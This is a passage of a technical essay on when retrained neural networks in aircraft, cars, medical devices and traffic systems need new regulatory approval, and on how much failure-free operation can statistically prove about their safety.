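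Comparing the weights before and after retraining would not show whether a new approval is needed. Training usually starts from random values, so a second run on the old data would also change almost every weight. Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen showed in 2021 that altering a single bit in the starting weights can lead to very different final weights. Engineers could also reorder the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, and the network would give the same output for every image even though most of the weights had moved. The decision should depend on whether the approval evidence still describes the network's behaviour. The rules use a rougher test, which is whether the change could affect safety or compliance.

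### One retrained network under four sets of rules

No single product falls under all the main rules on changes, so this section uses a hypothetical example of the same network in four products: the aircraft's traffic detector, a car's emergency braking system, a powered wheelchair that avoids obstacles, and a roadside camera that keeps traffic lights red while people are crossing. Each product is already approved for use in snow, but the evidence for its approval included little snow. Each maker retrains the network on snow images.

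In EU aviation law, point 21.A.91 of Part 21 divides design changes into minor and major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness, and every other change is major. An approved design organisation can usually approve minor changes itself, but major ones normally need approval from EASA.

EASA's existing software guidance is poorly suited to neural networks. Where a failure could have serious effects, the guidance treats a change to level A or B code as major, unless the change only varies a parameter within a range that the maker has already verified. A change to level C code counts as major only if it is deep, such as re-engineering the software for a new processor. A network's weights are parameters, but nobody can verify a safe range for each of several million weights, because the effect of one depends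 on the others. Retraining also leaves the code untouched, so someone reading the guidance literally could classify it as minor at level C, however much the network's behaviour had changed.

EASA acknowledges in Issue 02 that 21.A.91 may need new guidance for AI. It also lists point 21.A.31, on the type design (the approved description of the product), because it is still undecided which AI-related data belong to it. If the training set does, adding snow images is a design change even if the retrained network behaves the same. Until EASA settles this, the general test applies. A retraining that cuts the miss rate over snow from 20% to 6% has an appreciable effect on reliability, so "major" is the safer classification. If the original approval had excluded snow, lifting that limit would strengthen the case for "major".

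The AI Act covers the roadside camera, whose network is a safety component in road traffic. Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with Chapter III, Section 2 or alters the intended purpose. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment. The camera's purpose is the same, so an unplanned retraining is a substantial modification only if it affects compliance. The provider could argue that a more accurate camera complies at least as well as before. An authority could reply that Article 15 requires accuracy and robustness, and that the earlier tests were done on a different network.

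A provider can avoid this argument by determining changes in advance and describing them in the technical documentation. Under Article 43(4), such changes are not substantial modifications. That provision refers to systems that continue to learn after release, but the definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23) also excludes planned changes, so retraining in a laboratory should be treated the same way. The Act does not specify what tests a planned change must pass. The provider of a road traffic system assesses its own product, so even a new conformity assessment would not require an outsider to examine the retrained network.

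Systems released before the high-risk rules start may be unable to use this route. They are exempt until they undergo "significant changes", which the Act's recitals equate with substantial modifications. But they have had no initial conformity assessment under the Act in which their providers could have planned the retraining.

For the car, under UN Regulation 156, an authority audits the manufacturer's system for managing software updates and certifies it for up to three years. The manufacturer must record whether each update affects an approved system or adds or alters functions. If an update affects an approval, the manufacturer needs an extension or a new approval before release. The emergency brake depends on the network's output, so the manufacturer should at least consult the authority. But repeating the approval tests would reveal little about performance in snow, because the UN's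 tests for automatic emergency braking take place on a dry road. In the United States, no authority approves cars in advance, so a company such as Waymo can release an update without asking anyone.

The wheelchair is a medical device, so in the United States it needs clearance from the FDA. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness requires a new application, and the snow retraining is probably such a change. The FDA does not require a new application for a change it has already agreed to in a predetermined change control plan.

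| Product | Question that decides | Who answers it first | Likely result for the snow retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic detector (Part 21) | Does the change have an appreciable effect on airworthiness? | Approval holder | Major change, reviewed by EASA |
| Roadside camera (AI Act) | Is the change unplanned, and does it affect compliance or purpose? | Provider | New self-assessment, unless planned |
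| Emergency braking (Regulation 156) | Does the update affect an approved system? | Manufacturer | Probably an extension of the approval |
| Wheelchair (FDA) | Could the change significantly affect safety or effectiveness? | Manufacturer | New application, unless an authorised plan covers it |

In all four cases, the company that wants to make the change is the first to classify it. If the company wrongly decides that the change doesn't need a new approval, the authority may never see that decision.

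### What a predetermined change control plan contains

The FDA proposed these plans for learned devices in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a maker should include. The guidance is not binding, and the FDA's reissue of August 2025 describes the same three parts. The wheelchair's maker might fill them in as follows, with invented figures:

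1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes. The maker asks to retrain the network on images of snow-covered pavements, with the same camera, architecture and users.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will manage data, retrain, evaluate performance and release updates. It also fixes the acceptance criteria in advance. The new network must miss no more than 5% of obstacles in a fresh set of snow images, must be at most half a percentage point worse on the original test set, and must detect all of 200 dangerous kerbs that the old network detected.
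3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks. One risk is that the network learns to treat pale paving as snow and overlooks the edge of a step.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If the retrained network later meets the criteria, the maker can release it without another application. If it fails, or if the maker also replaces the camera, the plan does not cover the release. The law lets the FDA attach performance requirements to a plan and require the maker to notify the agency if a device stops working as intended under the plan.

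Most device makers get clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a plan that permits changes in advance, the law requires them to compare theirs with the version the FDA reviewed, not with a later version produced under the plan. Otherwise, other companies could use a version that no authority had examined as the benchmark for their own products.

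Most makers do not yet use these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 devices authorised in 2024, of which 28 (16.7%) had a plan, including 15 in radiology. The count does not show how many makers have since released an update under a plan, because a plan lets them do so without applying again.

### An update under an authorised plan

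Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. The FDA authorised the first version together with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which the company developed under that plan. Most of the researchers work for IMVARIA.

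The update involved more than retraining. Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 combines version 1 with a second network that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If those details are missing, the software uses version 1 alone.

Under the plan, version 2 had to meet the same fixed targets as version 1. Its sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it flags) had to be demonstrably above 30%, and its specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it does not flag) had to be demonstrably above 80%. It also had to be no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure, after allowing for chance. The company ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 2 passed, with sensitivity rising from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%, although chance could explain the improvements.

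The ten-point margin looks generous. Version 1 flagged 34 of the 83 patients with the disease. By a standard calculation, an update that missed four of those 34 and flagged no others with the disease would still have stayed within the margin. It would have failed the fixed target, because 30 of 83 is too few to establish a sensitivity above 30% at the usual 5% level. In this plan, the fixed target therefore protects patients better than the comparison with the previous version. It would also limit how far sensitivity could fall over a series of updates that each lose a little.

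The test set is fixed, and its 300 cases come from registries and trials that enrolled patients between 2005 and 2018. The result supports the claim that version 2 is no worse than version 1 on those patients, but it cannot show whether both versions are less accurate on scanners introduced since then.

### Better on average, worse on some cases

In software engineering, a regression is a fault in something that used to work. For a retrained model, it is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Sijie Yan and colleagues called these cases "negative flips" in a 2021 paper on image classifiers. Let *r* be the share of all cases that are regressions and *g* the share that the new version newly gets right. Then:

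new error rate = old error rate + *r* − *g*

An average therefore reveals only the difference between *r* and *g*. Suppose the avionics maker runs both versions of the traffic detector on 10,000 encounters (invented numbers again):

| Background | Encounters | Missed by old version | Missed by new version | Newly detected | Newly missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No snow | 9,000 | 180 | 207 | 90 | 117 |
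| Snow | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 150 | 10 |
| All | 10,000 | 380 | 267 | 240 | 127 |

The overall miss rate falls from 3.8% to 2.7%, but the new version misses 127 aircraft that the old one detected. For a flying school in southern Spain that never encounters snow, the miss rate would rise from 2% to 2.3%.

Retraining can cause regressions in several ways. If engineers continue training on snow images alone, the network may lose much of what it learned from other images. Mixing old and new images reduces this problem, but the network might still learn to ignore small bright spots, because over snow they are mostly glints, and then miss a white glider. Some regressions result only from the random starting point of training. EASA's Issue 02 includes an objective for applicants to analyse the stability of the learning algorithm, which broadly means how much the trained model changes when the training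 data change slightly. That analysis would give an approval holder some idea of the regressions to expect before retraining.

The Fibresolve figures give a rough regression rate. The two versions agreed on 290 of the 300 patients. Version 1 was right about 222 patients and version 2 about 228, so version 2 must have corrected eight errors and introduced two. The regression rate was therefore 2 in 222, or 0.9% of the cases version 1 got right.

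Both regressions were among the 137 patients with thin-slice diagnostic scans, the kind the product is intended for. In that group, version 2 corrected five errors and introduced two, a regression rate of 2 in 102. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report a paired test with a p-value of 1.00, which fits a comparison of how many patients each version flagged (63 in both cases). That result doesn't rule out a difference, because two versions can flag the same number of patients without flagging the same patients.

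These rates are probably low for a model update. If the two versions had made errors independently, there would have been about 53 regressions rather than two. Version 2 contains version 1 and sometimes uses nothing else, so the two make mostly the same errors. A network retrained from scratch doesn't contain the earlier version, so it would probably share fewer of its errors.

Waymo's school bus problem began with a software update, so it was a regression that appeared on the road. In a September 2026 paper, EASA says AI systems may be sensitive to model updates, among other things.

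Users' habits can make regressions more dangerous. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2019 that a more accurate update can make a person and an AI system perform worse together, because the person has learned when to trust the old version. A pilot who knows that the detector is weak over snow looks out of the window more carefully there, but has no reason to take extra care where the new version has become worse.

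An approval holder can test for regressions by running the old and new versions on the same cases, as IMVARIA did, and examining every case that only the old version got right. Acceptance criteria can then limit regressions separately from average performance, with stricter limits for dangerous cases. This comparison detects regressions only in conditions the test set covers, and it doesn't settle whether the old version's record in service counts as evidence for the new one.

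### Proposed triggers for a new approval

*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules for when a level D system would need a new approval. The approval holder would have to recertify if the dataset's distribution or the model's architecture changed by more than 30%, or if accuracy fell below a chosen threshold. A major change in operating conditions or a change in how the system handles uncertainty would also require recertification.

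Some of these triggers do not depend on a change to the product, unlike those in Part 21, the AI Act, Regulation 156 and the FDA's rules on changes. Under those rules, a frozen model can encounter entirely new conditions without any change for the maker to classify. A trigger based on the data would at least cover that case.

The 30% threshold has little support. Sridhar and colleagues do not derive it, cite a source for it, or specify how to measure a 30% change. Their case study is a network that identifies military and civilian vehicles from the air. They added random noise to the test images, measured 79% precision and 75% recall, and found that the drift in the network's predictions stayed below 30%, so no recertification was necessary. This shows that one disturbance fell below the threshold. To support the threshold itself, they would have to show that performance is usually acceptable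 below 30% and often unacceptable above it.

The flying school is a counterexample if "30%" means total variation distance. Its extra low sun produced a distance of only 0.25, but the miss rate more than doubled. A change of camera could far exceed the threshold and still be harmless.

A better trigger would start from the safety assessment. In the earlier example, the detector used up its safety margin at a miss rate of 4%. It missed 12% of aircraft in low sun and 1.5% otherwise, so with *s* as the share of low sun:

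0.12*s* + 0.015(1 − *s*) = 0.04, which gives *s* ≈ 24%

The approval holder could therefore act when low sun exceeds 24% of encounters, or preferably earlier. A condition would need no limit if the detector worked as well in it as elsewhere. This method only covers conditions that the approval holder has thought of and has an error rate for. For anything else, the approval holder still needs a trigger based on labelled errors.

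### Delay or stale evidence

Opponents of strict re-approval point out that it leaves a known fault in service while the authority reviews the repair. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the American surgeons' society SAGES, argues that without well-designed change control plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay improvements that would benefit patients. If every retraining requires a full review, a maker may also save up its repairs for one large release or leave small faults alone.

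Critics of advance permission worry that the authority approves a plan only once, using the test data and risks known at the time. Five years and ten updates later, the model may share little with the one the authority examined, and the acceptance tests may no longer resemble the conditions in service. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an unacceptable model will pass. Suppose a candidate model is just bad enough to be unacceptable and has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a maker tries twenty such candidates on independent test sets, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. If the maker reuses a single test set, the results are correlated and the chance is lower, but the maker gradually fits its models to that set.

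Which side is right depends largely on how quickly monitoring finds a bad update. The fleet of 200 aircraft meets another aircraft on a conflicting course 100 times a year. If ten of these meetings happen over snow, then at the miss rates in the table above, the new version would miss 1.4 fewer aircraft a year over snow and about 0.3 more elsewhere. Each year of delay would therefore mean about 1.1 more missed aircraft.

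Suppose that one update in ten has a hidden fault that adds two percentage points to the miss rate away from snow, and that a full review would always find it. Releasing such an update causes 1.8 more missed aircraft a year until someone notices the fault, or 0.18 a year averaged over all updates. On these assumptions, quick release is better unless a hidden fault stays undetected for more than about six times as long as the review would have taken, which is about three years for a six-month review. Operators with good labels could detect a fault of that size within weeks, but those whose labels come only from transponders might never detect one that affects gliders.

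The maker can reduce the risk while waiting for approval by limiting use, as Waymo did on freeways. For the traffic detector, warning pilots is better than switching it off over snow, because the old version still detects 80% of the aircraft there.

Staged release, in which a tenth of the fleet gets the update first, helps mainly when labels arrive late. With a three-month delay, a tenth of the fleet would fly 2,500 hours with a faulty version before the first result came back, compared with 25,000 for the whole fleet. If labels arrive promptly and it takes 450 labelled encounters to detect a fault, a tenth of the fleet needs ten times as long to supply them, and misses about as many aircraft in that time as the whole fleet would.

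A sensible compromise would combine advance permission with an expiry date. The authority could approve a plan for three years, for example, which is the maximum life of a certificate for an update process under Regulation 156. It could then require the maker to add recent cases from service to the test set before renewing the plan. The maker would also keep the old test set, because regressions are harder to find when the test and the model change at the same time.

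### Learning in operation

As the time between updates shrinks, retraining becomes learning in operation, in which the model's weights change while it is in use. No authority can review each version, because there may be a new one after every flight. The authority would instead have to approve the learning procedure and the limits on it, without seeing most of the resulting models.

Regulators disagree about whether to allow models that keep learning in service. FDA guidance on change control plans explicitly includes devices whose software implements changes automatically, which it also calls continuous learning. The AI Act's exemption for planned changes refers to the same kind of system. Regulation 156 is written for separate updates that a manufacturer can assess and record before release, which would be very difficult to do for a model that changes constantly.

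EASA has taken the strictest position, since its proposal, NPA 2025-07, rules out learning in operation for safety-related systems. EASA qualified this with "at this stage" in its statement to Halldale, so the position could change. EASA also announced that the draft Issue 03 of the concept paper extends to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. This need not conflict with the proposal, because engineers can finish such training in a simulator and freeze the model before approval.

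If the detector at the flying school learned in operation, it could adapt to low sun within months, without anyone having to notice the problem, collect images and apply for a change. However, it would need data on the aircraft it had missed, which are usually unavailable on board. Training it on its own outputs as if they were correct would reinforce its mistakes. It could learn from transponder signals instead, but it might then become better at detecting aircraft with transponders and worse at detecting gliders.

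Testing could not keep pace with the model's changes either. At 450 labelled encounters per 1,000 flight hours, one aircraft flying 500 hours a year needs two years to collect enough data to show whether its miss rate has doubled, and by then its model would have changed many times. Pooling the fleet's data would no longer solve this, because 200 aircraft learning separately would have 200 different models.

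## How much failure-free operation proves

If a learned component runs unchanged and without failure, its maker will eventually offer that record as evidence of safety. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on how rare failures need to be.

### The rule of three

Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in *t* hours is then:

P(no failure in *t* hours) = e^(−λ*t*)

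A high rate makes a clean record unlikely. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

e^(−λ*t*) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/*t* ≈ 3/*t*

If a component runs for *t* hours without a failure, and its failure rate is constant, the 95% upper confidence bound on that rate is 3/*t* per hour. So 3,000 hours without a failure support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 hours. One failure in that time raises the bound to 4.7/*t*, and two raise it to 6.3/*t*.

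If 5,000 airliners carry the same learned component and each flies 3,000 hours a year, the fleet flies 15 million hours a year. The table shows how long it must fly without a failure to support each failure-rate limit in aviation guidance for large aeroplanes.

| Failure rate | Severity class with this limit | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | Major | 300,000 | About a week |
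| 1 in 10 million hours | Hazardous | 30 million | 2 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | Catastrophic | 3 billion | 200 years |

EASA initially allows learned components only where the worst effect of a failure is no worse than major. A large fleet can therefore provide meaningful evidence for these functions. Small fleets take much longer. The 200 light aircraft in the earlier examples fly a combined 100,000 hours a year, so they would need three years to support even the first rate.

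Under this rule, a period long enough to support a given failure rate is also long enough to expect three failures at that rate. If the fleet's true rate of catastrophic failure were 1 in a billion hours, an average of three catastrophes would occur in the 200 years.

### Why testing cannot reach the lowest rates

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the system would fail once every 10 billion hours on average. The expected wait for the first failure is 1.1 million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

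They also examined two possible shortcuts. One was the reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the improvement after each past repair. They fitted such a model to data from a real program and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The other was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. This works very well if the versions fail independently, but John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than expected under independence. Testing may not reveal the problem in a more reliable system. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and some two of the three fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no shared failure, yet the system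 would fail over 300 times as often as it would if the versions failed independently.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which treats the unknown failure rate as something an assessor can hold beliefs about. Their assessor starts out knowing nothing and treats all rates as equally plausible. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further *t* hours without one is:

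P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. An assessor who wants an even chance of a million hours after testing for only 1,000 must have believed something close to that before the test. In one example, the assessor had to start with a 46% probability of a million failure-free hours.

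Littlewood and Strigini point out that a target of one failure in a billion hours still implies about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The aviation software standard of the time set no numerical limits for software errors because its writers did not trust any method of estimating them. It relied instead on good engineering practice, which Littlewood and Strigini considered far short of the assurance needed.

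For cars, the best-known calculation comes from the RAND Corporation. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The rule of three then requires 275 million miles without a death to show that self-driving cars are no worse. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. Showing that the cars are actually better takes much longer, because the test must then distinguish two similar rates:

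| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without this outcome to show a rate no worse than human | Miles to show a rate 20% better than human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The last column assumes that the cars really are 20% better and gives the test an 80% chance of showing it at 95% confidence.

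A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, objected that the fleet of 100 cars is arbitrary. A fleet of 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated for measuring the death rate to within 20%. The arithmetic is right, but those would be customers' cars, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could demonstrate before selling any. A fleet that large could collect the evidence, provided the public accepts the risk in the meantime.

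### Adding prior confidence conservatively

Engineers start with some knowledge from development records and test results. An ordinary Bayesian analysis could use this knowledge, but the assessor would have to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which is very hard to justify. Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others have developed a less demanding method called conservative Bayesian inference. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, the assessor states only a few beliefs that can be defended, then uses whichever probability distribution fits those beliefs and leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

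Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a component fails at most once in a million hours, and wants to be 95% confident that it fails at most once in 100,000 hours. In the worst case, the 80% sits exactly at one in a million. The other 20% sits just above one in 100,000, where failures are too frequent for the claim but still rare enough to stay hidden for a long time. After *t* hours without a failure, the odds in favour of the claim are:

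(0.8/0.2) × e^(−*t*/1,000,000) / e^(−*t*/100,000) = 4 × e^(0.000009*t*)

Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, takes about 173,000 failure-free hours instead of the 300,000 that the rule of three requires. It takes 83,000 hours if the initial confidence is 90%, and 327,000 if it is 50%, which is longer than under the rule of three.

Prior confidence reduces the operation required by the same proportion at lower failure rates, but the lowest rates remain impractical to demonstrate. An assessor who was already 80% confident of at most one failure in 10 billion hours could support a claim of one in a billion after 115 years of the airliner fleet's operation rather than 200. The assessor would also have to explain where the 80% came from. Relatively high prior confidence could reduce a self-driving car's test miles to a feasible number, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*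 (2021) says, but most of the final confidence would then come from evidence gathered before the test.

The method may be more useful for deciding how quickly to expand deployment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes work by Bishop and colleagues on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys in stages and each stage's safe operation supports a prediction about a limited period ahead. A short horizon helps because, by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, after two years without a failure the airliner fleet has only an even chance of two more years without one, but a 96% chance of another month without one.

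### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo has driven enough miles without a human driver to test some of Kalra and Paddock's expectations. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two comparisons with human drivers by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues. Over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80% lower than the human rate, and its rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower. The injury result agrees with the arithmetic, since at the human injury rate in *Driving to Safety*, demonstrating an 80% reduction takes fewer than 10 million miles, compared with 161 million for a 20% reduction.

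The later comparison, which *Traffic Injury Prevention* published in 2025 after peer review, covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and divides crashes into eleven types. Waymo did best in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Such collisions with a reported injury were 96% less frequent than for human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those in which an airbag deployed were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Across all types together, crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse were also significantly less frequent, and Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any type.

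Kusano and his colleagues work for Waymo, and their data come from the company's own mileage figures and its crash reports to NHTSA. They matched the human benchmarks to the same cities, road types and vehicle types, but human drivers do not report every crash, so the true benchmark is uncertain. Insurance data also support the result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares only the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage figures. Its findings are consistent with the result, but they cannot show how often crashes happen.

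Fatal crashes remain the hardest to judge. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), human drivers in the United States have had about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014. At that rate, 56.7 million miles would produce 0.6 to 0.8 fatal crashes on average, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about an even chance of none. Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026. A fleet with the human crash rate would have a 6% to 11% chance of driving that far without a fatal crash, so even a record of no fatal crashes would have narrowly missed the usual 5% standard. The national rate also includes rural roads, so it is a poor benchmark for city streets.

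With so few events, the result can also depend on how analysts count a single crash. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, one of them an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. A comparison that counts crashes regardless of fault must include this one. One death raises the mileage required in Kalra and Paddock's calculation from 275 million to 435 million.

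### When old hours stop counting

All these calculations assume that the system and its use stay the same. Strigini, whom Jones (2025) quotes in the mailing-list discussion, defended the RAND conclusion on this condition. His examples of what must not change were a car's surroundings and pattern of driving.

If the failure rate does change, the rule of three limits only its average over the whole period. Suppose the airliner fleet flies for two years without a failure, which supports a limit of 1 failure in 10 million hours, but conditions change a month before the end. The fleet has flown only 1.25 million hours since then, so the record from the new conditions supports a limit of only 1 in about 420,000 hours, which is 24 times higher. If the true rate had jumped to 1 in 2 million hours after the change, the fleet would still have a 54% chance of finishing the month without a failure.

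Software updates have the same effect. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* says that testing must use the same version of the software as the claim it supports. If the maker updates the component every month, no version flies more than 1.25 million hours, and the bound stays at 1 in 420,000 hours however many years the fleet flies. To support a bound of 1 in 10 million hours, the maker would have to go two years without an update, leaving known weaknesses unfixed.

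Waymo's 56.7 million miles also cover many software releases, so they are good evidence that the company has kept producing safe software but weaker evidence about its newest release. The update that made its cars pass stopped school buses caused no reported collision, so it would not have affected the crash rates. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) accounts for updates by fitting reliability growth models to 51 months of takeovers by Waymo's test drivers, and recommends these models as an aid to planning tests. Littlewood and Strigini warn that most such models assume perfect repairs or average out setbacks, whereas the harm from a bad repair has no upper limit.

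A large fleet can also collect hours too quickly to fly in a full range of conditions. The 300,000 hours that support a rate of 1 in 100,000 might all come from one week in June. They would include no snow and little low winter sun, and flying another 10,000 aircraft that week would not fill those gaps.

The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If crews notice only one in ten, the bound becomes 30/*t*, and establishing the same failure rate takes ten weeks instead of one. For the traffic detector, the share of failures noticed could be far lower, so the maker would need another source of correct answers before it could call any period failure-free.

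Even a record of a failure may lack important details. Salako and Muhammad studied a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. A log might list four errors in 50,000 decisions without distinguishing needless interventions from missed dangers. They found that an assessor using such a log can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to interpret it cautiously.

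### Carrying a record over to a new version

A maker that has retrained its model will want to keep some credit for the old version's record. The usual argument is that the new version is at least as good, so the old record still applies. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) works out what this argument supports when the assessor is not certain that the new version is at least as good.

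The measure is the probability that the system fails on a demand, meaning an occasion when it has to act. In one example, the assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails on at most one demand in 1,000. The table shows the new system's worst-case expected failure probability for different levels of the assessor's confidence that it is no worse than the old one.

| Failure-free demands on the new system | 90% confident it is no worse | 99% confident it is no worse |
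|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0017 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

The old system's record proves little about the new one if the new one hasn't been tested. An assessor who is 90% confident that the new system is no worse than the old one still has to allow for a failure on one demand in nine, because a worse system could fail every time. A few failure-free tests make that very unlikely, and 1,000 bring the estimate close to the old system's bound.

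Further tests then stop helping. With these beliefs, the estimate cannot fall below 1 in 1,000, because the assessor allows for both systems failing exactly that often. It can fall lower if the assessor also has some confidence that the old system contains no faults at all. With 50% confidence in this, and 90% confidence that the new system is no worse, the estimate after 10,000 demands is 0.000037. Verification might justify such confidence for a simple conventional program, but not for a traffic detector with a measured miss rate of 2%.

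An assessor who is certain that a new system is no worse than the old one might reuse all their beliefs about the old system's failure probability as the starting point for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this is optimistic, even though it looks cautious. In one of their examples, the new system has handled 100,000 demands without failure, and the shortcut gives an estimate of 0.000009, about a third of the worst-case estimate of 0.000026. If the old system was bad, the new one might be just good enough to pass the tests and still be worse than the shortcut predicts.

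Whether a retrained network is "no worse" also depends on where it operates. The detector retrained on snow images did better overall but slightly worse at the flying school in southern Spain. The maker could therefore be confident in the new version for the whole fleet and still be wrong about that school.

According to Littlewood and colleagues, the same mathematics should apply when the system does not change but its surroundings do. Their example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4 in the mistaken belief that the new rocket would place no greater demands on it. Ariane 5 broke up less than a minute into its first flight in 1996.

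Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the idea to a self-driving car that has evidence from winter and will next drive in summer. In their example, difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that the car is at least as safe in summer. In that case, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. A company with summer evidence could not use the same argument for winter.

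## Whether operational experience can replace evidence gathered before approval

If a record in service can support a claim about a component's safety, a maker might ask why it should produce so much evidence before the record begins. The argument for approving a learned component mainly on service experience has five steps:

1. Real operation is the distribution that matters.
2. Tests before approval only approximate it.
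3. A fleet in service gathers data faster than any test programme.
4. The maker can make early exposure safe.
5. Approval can therefore rest on service experience.

### Operation compared with tests

Generalization evidence gathered before approval applies only to the distribution of cases the developers chose, while cases from service come from the conditions the product actually meets, so nobody has to list the relevant parameters beforehand. For example, more test cases of the original kind would not have closed the gap between Epic's figures for its sepsis model and the model's results in Michigan's hospitals.

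However, ordinary operation yields few examples of rare and dangerous conditions. The fleet of 200 light aircraft in the earlier examples records 45,000 labelled encounters a year. A condition that occurs once in 100,000 encounters would turn up about once every two years, whereas a test crew could stage it a hundred times in a few weeks. Engine makers fire dead birds into running engines for the same reason. Conditions also change, for example with the seasons, so past operation only approximates future operation.

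*MLEAP*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, reports on a two-year research project for EASA that tested methods for judging whether a dataset is complete and representative. The project identified more than fifteen factors that influence the answer, and no method could isolate even a few of them. All the methods "remain fuzzy in the information they provide" and need expert analysis. An authority that accepts a test set as representative is therefore relying partly on judgement.

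But service data are usually less reliably labelled than test data. Developers know the correct output for every test case, while many of a traffic detector's misses in service go unrecorded. The maker has reason to want both kinds of data, because service data better represent the conditions in which the detector is used.

### Who bears the risk while data accumulate

The third step is true of large fleets, although even they gather experience too slowly to reveal the rarest failures. A more basic problem is that the fleet does not exist until somebody has approved the product. The maker could start in another country or with a less critical function, but then the operating conditions or the consequences of an error would differ from those covered by the approval it wants.

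One way to make early operation safer is a Simplex architecture, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends. A learned controller runs the system unless a monitor detects a violation, in which case a simpler, verified controller takes over. This suits a taxiing aircraft better than a traffic detector, which has no simpler system to take over.

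A human supervisor is another common safeguard. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. People are bad at watching a system that rarely fails, so the supervisor is likely to become less attentive as the system improves.

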